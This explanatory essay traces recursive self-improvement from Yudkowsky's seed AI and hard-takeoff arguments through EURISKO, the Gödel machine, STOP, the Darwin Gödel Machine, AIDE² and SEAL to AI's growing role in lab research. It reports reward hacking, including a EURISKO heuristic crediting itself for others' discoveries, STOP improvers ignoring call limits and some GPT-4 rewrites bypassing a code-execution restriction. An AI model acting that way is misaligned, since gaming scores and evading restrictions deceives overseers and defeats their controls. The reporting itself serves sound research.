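1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

improvements, including the first. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2. If *r* is 0.9, it is 10, and if *r* is 0.99, it is 100. Once *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. The AI's ability could therefore rise gradually, and seem to make little difference for years, until a small further rise took *r* past 1.

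But *r* might never reach 1, or it might fall again as the AI used up the easier improvements. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew when self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that. He noted only that reaching that point might not require much intelligence, since evolution had produced general intelligence without having any. This is weak support for a sharp change, because evolution also took billions of years. In the debate collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson later objected that bursts of tools improving one another usually run out quickly.

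The domino comparison also leaves out time, since an endless chain can still be slow if each domino takes a year to fall. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study, treats the time for one trip around the feedback loop as pivotal but neglected. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. A seed AI that edited its own code might complete a round in minutes, but pre-training a large model takes weeks or months.

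### Would AI stay at the human level?

Yudkowsky argued that AI could remain well below or well above the human level, but not at it. Humans, he wrote, are just the first species to become intelligent enough for rapid cultural growth, and therefore the first to ask the question. Their intelligence does not mark a limit that evolution reached, so he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI stopped at exactly that level.

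An AI could also get past the human level in several ways. It could run on more hardware, even without changing its own code. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the prefrontal capacity of human ancestors had grown about sixfold in five million years, relative to other primates. Computing power was then doubling every 18 months, a rate that gives sixfold growth in 3.9 years. He acknowledged that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, but still found the comparison impressive. For AI to remain at the human level, something would have to block all of these ways at the same point.

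This is a strong argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it gives little indication of how long AI would take to pass through the human range. If progress is slow everywhere, it will be slow there too, without any coincidence. A large contribution from AI also doesn't guarantee a sudden acceleration. An AI that contributed as much as all the programmers together would only double the pace of their work. An explosion would require its contribution to keep rising steeply after that.

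Progress could also slow near the human level because a system that learns mainly by imitating people has plenty of examples of human work but none of anything much better. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have learned from its own experience in simulated worlds, so he had no reason to consider this problem. AlphaZero overcame it in chess by teaching itself, but chess has clear rules and a definite winner, which much of research lacks.

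Yudkowsky's other reason has held up better. He saw no grounds for expecting an AI to have a human balance of abilities, because AI and people differ so much in design and hardware. The uneven abilities of today's systems support his view that human-equivalent AI is unlikely to exist for long, or perhaps at all. They also make the claim less dramatic, because AI can spend many years above the human level in some respects and below it in others.

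### A more careful theory than its reputation

The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, defines a seed AI as one that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". It would start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's 1999 message but leaves out most of what he had added by 2002.

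In *Levels*, Yudkowsky expected people to do almost all the work in the early stages. He wrote that developers could not rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core, and that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected that a young AI could improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied. In a February 2002 mailing-list reply, *AI: This is how we do it*, he guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI improve itself, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

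In *Milestones*, Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as a climb that continues, without significant further human input, until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. An AI that had only started to modify its own code would not qualify.

The bolder reputation still has some basis in his writing. In the same message, he said a hard takeoff would probably begin well before the AI was equivalent to a human, once it had a humanlike kind of intelligence. He advised developers to allow, for safety, for a takeoff starting even earlier, while they were still working on general intelligence, but to assume when planning the work that even humanlike intelligence would take a great deal of effort. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) similarly thought AI might go far beyond the human level very quickly, and he designed his safety measures for that case. Reading these precautions as forecasts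 makes the theory seem much more confident than it was.

Yudkowsky ended *Levels* by saying he intended to try to build such a mind as soon as his organisation found the funding. He later wrote on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete".

### What the design depended on

Seed AI first required code that the AI could read and change. Yudkowsky knew that ordinary code was hard to modify this way. He called it "crystalline" because one wrong bit can crash a program, whereas a small change to a neural network usually makes it only slightly worse. He noted that this also makes neural networks easier to train. But computers can copy a program exactly and record every step it takes, which the brain cannot do for its own workings. He hoped that a codic modality would eventually overcome the fragility of code.

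The AI would learn its concepts instead of having programmers write them, so legible source code would not have been enough. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to store what it learned in a form that its other parts could examine and alter, which the weights of today's models do not allow.

The design also required programmers to work out which parts a mind needs and to build primitive versions that functioned together. Yudkowsky thought neural networks could learn any problem that was easy enough for the available computing power, but he did not regard them as a substitute for a complete system. Computing power then grew enormously, and networks could learn a wider range of problems. Developers now train large networks by fairly general methods, without having to write a concept of "three" by hand. Good's older idea of a vast neural network was a better guess at how people would build capable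 AI.

A seed AI also had to understand its own workings. Yudkowsky imagined an AI called Aisa that notices which of its rules of thumb succeed in which situations and gives the successful ones more computing time. By the fourth epoch of understanding, it would also know how its source code produced its intelligence and could work out which changes would help. He contrasted this with evolution, which makes random changes and keeps those that work, and asked why anyone building an intelligent system would use such an unintelligent method.

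In modern AI development, people and agents choose promising changes, but they usually cannot predict the results, so they have to train or run the new version and measure its performance. AIDE², for example, rejected most of the rewrites it tested. AI can therefore improve without understanding itself, but each failed attempt takes time and computing power. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have saved much of both by identifying the right changes in advance.

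## Self-rewriting programs that have been built

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat left much of the judging to his program, and Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a mathematical proof that each change would help. Since 2023, most researchers have tested the new version and compared its score with the old version's.

### EURISKO

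Lenat built EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s, about two decades before Yudkowsky described seed AI. It grew out of AM, an earlier program that explored mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". AM started with simple ideas about sets and arrived at prime numbers, but then produced fewer and fewer interesting results. Lenat concluded that its heuristics suited sets, and that it could not develop new ones for the concepts it had reached.

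EURISKO could apply its heuristics to other heuristics. Each was a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth, and another heuristic could change any of these. A rule about extreme cases could lead to a rule about nearly extreme cases. The second rule proved useful for designing fleets in Traveller, a science fiction war game. EURISKO's fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat usually left the program running overnight and culled its results in the morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. Most of what is known about EURISKO comes from his own papers.

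EURISKO raised the worth of any heuristic that contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and at first Lenat could not see why. It was looking for valuable discoveries by other heuristics and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually blocked them from editing a small part of it.

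EURISKO's progress eventually stalled too. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language it used. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, and a small change usually produced nonsense. Lenat had to develop a language in which small changes to heuristics made sense. EURISKO could explore the possibilities this language offered, but it could not invent the next language once it had exhausted them.

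In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky cited EURISKO as a program whose improvements triggered too few further improvements. In the domino calculation, its *r* was below 1. Lenat decided that programs needed far more general knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) classed Lenat's program as "human-assisted, non-autonomous". He proposed a machine that would rewrite itself without help, but only after proving that the change was useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

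The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can use any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the cost of each operation, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility *u*, such as the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

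*u*(switch to the new code now) > *u*(keep the old code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A rewrite therefore has to be better than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber proves that each one is globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine's proof also accounts for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, because these affect utility too. The machine could rewrite any part of its software, including its proof searcher, and even its goal if the new goal were better by the standard of the old one.

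Some of the proofs would be easy, such as showing that a small change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth making in a machine that will run for years. But the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. Schmidhuber was not worried, because he thought people could do little with such improvements either, but engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

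The search for proofs would also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial method tries short programs that generate proofs, and it gives each program a share of the computing time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program needs only 20 steps to produce the proof, a computer running a billion steps per second could take about 60,000 years to get there. The machine might eventually replace this method with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow one.

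For today's agents, it is also unclear what the axioms would be. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding tools to a coding agent. Whether more tools help depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a testing tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another. It is much easier to add the tool and see what happens than to prove beforehand that it will help.

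Schmidhuber himself had used testing rather than proof in the 1990s. His "success-story algorithm" let a learning program modify itself and periodically undid changes that had not led to faster gains in reward. He considered proof much more powerful in theory. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of the Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful agents based on language models existed. These agents made it practical to replace proof with testing because they could suggest changes worth testing.

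### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks the language model GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so the researchers could have it improve itself. In each round,

*I*(next) = *I*(current) applied to *I*(current),

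and the score of an improver is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of test tasks. Each new improver carries out the next round, whereas in AIDE² the improver always stayed the same.

The first test task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten 0s and 1s, where some of the training examples had the wrong label. Over five runs, the average score on new examples rose during one to three rounds of self-improvement. The researchers then tried one of the better improvers, which had been through four rounds, on five other tasks without further changes.

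| Task | Original improver | Self-improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Finding the hidden pattern without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations at low cost | 20.6% | 22.1% |

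The gains depended on the model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. Some of its changes were harmless in the short programs in the test tasks but damaged the improver's longer code.

STOP was also vulnerable to reward hacking. When the researchers did not enforce a limit on calls to the model, improvers that ignored the limit scored better, so the process selected them. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy score of over 1,000%. In a separate test of 10,000 rewrites, about 0.4% of those by GPT-4 appeared to bypass a restriction on running code, and an explicit warning did not reduce the rate.

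Because GPT-4 itself never changed, Zelikman and colleagues do not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement. They also did not think STOP's improvers were better than the ones experts wrote by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite could make every later version worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, the system picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reviews the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

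Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems in existing software, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could edit individual lines, make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

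The archive improved the results. A version that always built on the highest-scoring agent reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. The eventual winner's ancestors included two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that had scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

Selection also made the results look better than they were. The researchers chose among agents using only 50 Polyglot tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores partly rewards luck, so the winners need a separate test.

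Further tests gave mixed results. The agent developed on SWE-bench also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. But the agent developed on Polyglot scored only 36.8% on that benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly better than the original agent's 35.6%.

The underlying models and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

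### AIDE² and its two loops

AIDE², which Weco AI described in September 2026, has a stricter rule for accepting changes and a more careful set of tests. In its inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a task, such as making a model's predictions more accurate. The agent edits the program repeatedly, and gets a public score after each attempt, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. It then submits one version, which the system scores on private data withheld from the agent. The agent's grade is its average private score across all the tasks.

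In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the best research agent so far, and the system keeps the rewrite only if it earns a higher grade. Because the budget is fixed, a research agent cannot improve its grade by spending more. The private data make it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks in the public score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites beat the current best on the public score but lost on the private one.

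Srikanth and colleagues drew the tasks from machine learning, difficult optimisation puzzles and agent harness design. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because testing each rewrite cost much more than proposing it.

The first research agent was a pared-down version of an older Weco product. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, which raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The last improvement came at step 85. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The human-built agent also proposed all the rewrites, so the two years spent engineering it contributed to the higher score. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

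The original agent always built on its best attempt so far. The final agent chooses among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, and regularly continues its best solution in a different style in case it has got stuck. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which left more of the budget for new attempts. When the researchers replayed the runs, they found that another addition, meant to prevent the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, had never changed the agent's choice.

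The final grade may partly reflect luck, because the system selected agents for high grades. The researchers therefore compared the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the run.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
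| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (a weather-forecasting model) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvement over the original agent is clear on all four. The lead over the human-built agent is large on ALE-Bench but well within the margin of error on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from a single task and three runs per agent.

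Reward hacking fell as well, even though the grade did not measure it directly. The researchers asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speedups held when the code ran in a real training program. The original agent's code failed this check in 55% of cases, the final agent's in 32% and the human-built agent's in 39%. Testing on private data may have favoured genuine solutions, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

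A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original harness scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness gave Fable 5 no measurable advantage.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues separately tested whether AIDE² had become better at improving agents, which these results don't show. In what they call an ignition test, the agent from step 47 did the rewriting in place of the human-built one. Each improver had 50 steps per run to improve a copy of the step-47 agent.

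The average final grades were almost the same, 0.780 with the machine-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one, and the main run had ended at 0.778. The researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between individual grades as small compared with the variation from run to run, so the gap between the two averages means very little. One possible explanation is that a harness could do little more for Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. If so, a better improver would not have raised the final grade, and speed would be the more useful measure. The machine-improved agent did get close to its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out chance, and more would have been too expensive.

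Zhang and colleagues had a more encouraging result with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When they kept the original agent as the improver throughout, progress soon tapered off, but agents that modified themselves kept improving. The original agent was deliberately simple, however, so it was much easier to beat as an improver than Weco's product. Together, the two experiments suggest that self-improvement can turn a crude improver into a decent one. Neither shows that it can produce improvers better than the best human-built ones, or that each improvement makes the next one easier.

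Researchers have since worked on the improvement process itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, which is closer to what matters for long-term progress. Another system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the program that proposes changes.

### Changing the model as well

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model change its weights by writing its own training material. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all left their models' weights unchanged. SEAL gives the model a passage of text and asks it to list some implications. It then trains the model on the passage and the list, and tests whether the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

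SEAL also trains the model to write better material. For each passage, the model writes several lists, and the system trains a separate copy on each. It finds out which copy answers the questions best, then trains the model to produce more lists like the one that copy learned from. After two rounds of this with 50 passages each, the model had become a better author of its own lessons:

- With no training on the passage, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly.
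- Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%.
- Adding its own lists, before it had learned to write better ones, gave 39.7%.
- Lists by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%.
- Its own lists after SEAL's training gave 47.0%.

In a second experiment, a small model chose its own training settings and ways of varying the examples for a set of visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but it reached 100% with settings chosen by people. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right training.

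SEAL makes a model better at improving itself, but only within narrow limits. Further rounds brought smaller gains, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds because the system had to train and test a copy of the model each time. People also had to supply the questions, and the training method stayed fixed. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, but the system it describes also limits the model to choosing data and settings for a fixed method.

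*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, an October 2026 survey by Zhou, Yu and colleagues, describes several newer systems that change the model in other ways. In ACE, a model writes programs while an adversary writes tests to make them fail, and training on the results updates both. RISE compares a model before and after a round of training, extends the change in the same direction to create a "teacher", and trains the model to imitate that teacher. Other researchers have begun to adapt a model's weights and its harness together.

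These methods adjust an existing model rather than design a new one. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite the program that trains their underlying model, but left this for later because it would take so much computing power. AI companies use agents to help build successor models, but those agents work as part of a large organisation.

### Where the score comes from

Self-rewriting programs work, but mostly by changing the harness around a fixed model and using an external score to decide which changes to keep. EURISKO's best-known success also relied on an external measure, since it came in a war game whose rules determined which fleet won. When the program had to judge the worth of its own heuristics, one of them could get credit for the others' work.

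The wider research follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that improvements are stronger when the signal is more reliable. Self-training does well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and worse where it cannot.

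Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that outside scores are least helpful for the most important discoveries. A new concept may be valuable only because of later work it makes possible, and a test designed beforehand cannot measure that. They give entropy and the gene as examples. EURISKO had a version of this problem. It needed new ways to represent heuristics, and the value of a new representation would have become clear only after EURISKO had used it for a while.

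The same thing can happen with ordinary changes. Zhou and colleagues imagine an agent whose searches for papers keep failing. It edits its own code to record more detail about each request, and finds from the new records that it has been writing dates in the wrong format, which it can then fix. The first edit made the repair possible but did not raise the score, so a system like AIDE² would have rejected it. The Gödel machine's rule would count the later benefit if the machine could prove it. The Darwin Gödel Machine could keep the edit in its archive without proof, and a later agent might build on it.

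## Where AI systems now take part in building AI systems

Self-rewriting programs have mostly changed the harness around a fixed model. AI companies give agents a much wider range of work, and the results go into new models. It is hard to estimate how much of model-building this covers without a list of AI researchers' tasks. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The first task in its entry for computer research scientists is developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which is broad enough to cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

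Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a more detailed list. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases:

- Decide: choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: coming up with research ideas and specifying what engineers should build.
- Build: writing code and assembling datasets.
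- Run: carrying out training and tests, maintaining the hardware and serving the model to users.
- Analyse: interpreting experiments, studying models and following outside research.
- Communicate: sharing findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

The phases are steps in the researchers' work rather than stages in a model's development from data collection to deployment. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training, but some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would have appeared under every stage.

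Its researchers also rated how far current AI automates each task. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The researchers admit that the ratings are subjective and warn that future AI might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, which the list would miss.

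### From chatbots to a research intern

Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their code and documents by hand. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. From 2025, agents could write and edit whole files, and by 2026 engineers were giving them hours of work at a time.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company reached it. By an intern, OpenAI means an AI system that can take on research that someone else has clearly specified, even if it would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

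By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly equivalent to everyone in the organisation running one agent around the clock. Use was uneven, with the median researcher spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices and those in the top tenth each spending more than $7,000.

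Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time, so the change was quick. But running time measures effort, not results. An agent that spends all night on an approach that fails still adds almost two workdays to the total, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the research.

### Deciding what to work on

This phase has changed least since 2023. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

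The fraction could understate the agents' influence, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to set up an experiment, while the decision to run it fits in one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still make the decisions about priorities, results and deployment. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes the same division of labour across the industry.

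Anthropic compares the tasks it gives Claude with those it gives employees as they gain experience. A new employee might repair a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Claude can now take on problems of the middle kind, where people supply the goal but not the method. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its staff in choosing goals.

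Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI, made a similar point to Der Spiegel (2026). He said that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Today's models cannot do this, so people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve.

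### Designing methods and experiments

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) found that the researchers interviewed considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, because AI was weak in reasoning, novelty and reliability. They predicted that automation would soon focus on coding, and might range from better assistants to autonomous agents. They were right about coding, but agents have since begun to design experiments too, at least when given a clear problem.

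The best example is a project Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are, and researchers can study this in advance using two models of different strength. The stronger model trains on the weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. Its performance is expected to fall between the weaker model's own performance and what the stronger model achieves when it trains on correct answers.

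Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between these results. A group of agents based on Claude recovered 97%. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could score 80, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to about 65, and the agents' method would bring it to a little over 79. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and tried again.

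The agents also worked many more hours, 800 in total, compared with perhaps 80 for two people working for a week. The computing cost about $18,000, or a little over $22 per hour of agent work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

An outside test produced much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new post-training method. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for training, which equals 125 days on one chip. The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

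Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous assessment, but made training much slower. With the same training time it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older methods the model had already learned. The researchers then tried newer models that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on part of the paper's, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

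The two projects compared the agents with different human work, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's agents had to beat what two researchers could do in a week. Epoch AI's had to match a published success, and for every such paper, many other ideas failed and were never written up. Epoch AI also started from a strong existing method, which left less room for easy gains. Agents can evidently design useful experiments around a fixed measure of success, but neither project shows that they can regularly produce methods that companies would want in their next model.

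### Building code and data

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure is based on lines of code, so a routine line counts the same as one that contains an important idea. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equally good by mid-2026.

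Google's figures show that people can remain closely involved even when AI writes most of the code. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement on a Chinese technology site, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code as of November. But only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) went through with little human interaction. Most of this work would be at level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The figures cover Google's code in general, most of which is presumably unrelated to training models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has provided more direct evidence of AI helping to build AI, with the model that made its own training more efficient.

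Anthropic tracks progress by giving each new model the same task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

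The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already done a lot of work on Anthropic's real training code, so these numbers don't mean that the company can now train its models 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models, because the starting code stays the same. It also covers only work where a computer can measure success quickly, which is where agents have improved fastest.

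AI also influences its successors more directly, by producing data to train them. In traditional post-training, people write sample answers for a model to imitate. Developers can instead have a model write the answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program or another model checks the attempts, and the developers train on the ones that pass.

It may seem odd that a model can produce lessons from which a model of the same ability can learn. The method works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Suppose that a model solves a difficult problem in one attempt out of ten. In 20 attempts, it has a chance of

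1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

of finding at least one correct solution. A successor that trains on many such solutions can learn to solve similar problems at the first attempt. The successor may then solve harder problems occasionally, which provides material for another round.

Owen and Bye list creating datasets among the things AI can already do, and cite DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers had one version of the model write solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and used them to train the final version and several smaller models. People chose the problems and decided what counted as a good solution. In subjects where answers are hard to check, a model trained this way may learn the earlier model's mistakes as well as its skills.

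### Running the training

Long training runs on thousands of chips often have problems. Epoch AI divides this phase into monitoring the runs, keeping the hardware working, and making sure finished models respond reliably to users. Monitoring includes noticing problems early and correcting the run.

At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem, access to the computing cluster, and little else. Claude went through the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. In 2023, a chatbot might have suggested possible causes, but an engineer would have had to test them one by one.

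Such work has become more common at OpenAI too. In January 2026, agents there mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and run monitoring. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments failed to run. Fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI does not know of another channel where they ask people instead.

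In August 2026, OpenAI researchers who run experiments ran more of them per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably contributed to the increase, but OpenAI's computing power also grew considerably, so the agents' contribution cannot be measured from the count alone.

### A model that helped to create itself

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI said had been "instrumental in creating itself". According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, the model helped debug its own training runs, manage the systems that would deploy it, and find out why some of its tests had failed.

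A model can contribute to its own training before it is finished, because training produces a series of working versions, each usually somewhat better than the last. If an early version finds a fault in the training code, engineers can fix it and later versions benefit. The early version does not need to know anything about its own weights, and the ordinary training algorithm still makes all the changes to them. An equally capable coding model from another company could have found the same fault.

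OpenAI's phrase is therefore accurate in a modest sense. The model did some of the engineering in the project that produced it, but it did not work out how its own intelligence was produced and then redesign it, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would have done.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that some people see the use of AI in AI research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET held a workshop on the subject in 2025 and found that experts disagreed about how far such automation would go. The mundane view has some merit, since programmers have used software to find faults in other software for decades. But those tools look for kinds of fault that someone has anticipated. An agent that tracks down the cause of an unfamiliar failure from a brief description does work that companies used to hire engineers to do.

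### Analysing and grading the results

In this phase, researchers work out what an experiment has shown and whether they can trust the result. A basic version of this work is to rerun a published paper's code on its data and confirm the results. In 2024, AI systems succeeded on about one in five tasks in CORE-Bench, a standard benchmark for this. Anthropic reports that fifteen months later they had almost reached the maximum score.

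AI also grades other AI, during training and afterwards. Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge which outputs are good, and a program that checks sums or runs code cannot be used to judge whether an explanation is clear. People used to compare answers by hand, but a language model can now do much of this by scoring each answer against written criteria. The people who write the criteria still influence the result, but the grader applies them to far more answers than anyone could read, and its scores determine how the weights of the model being trained change.

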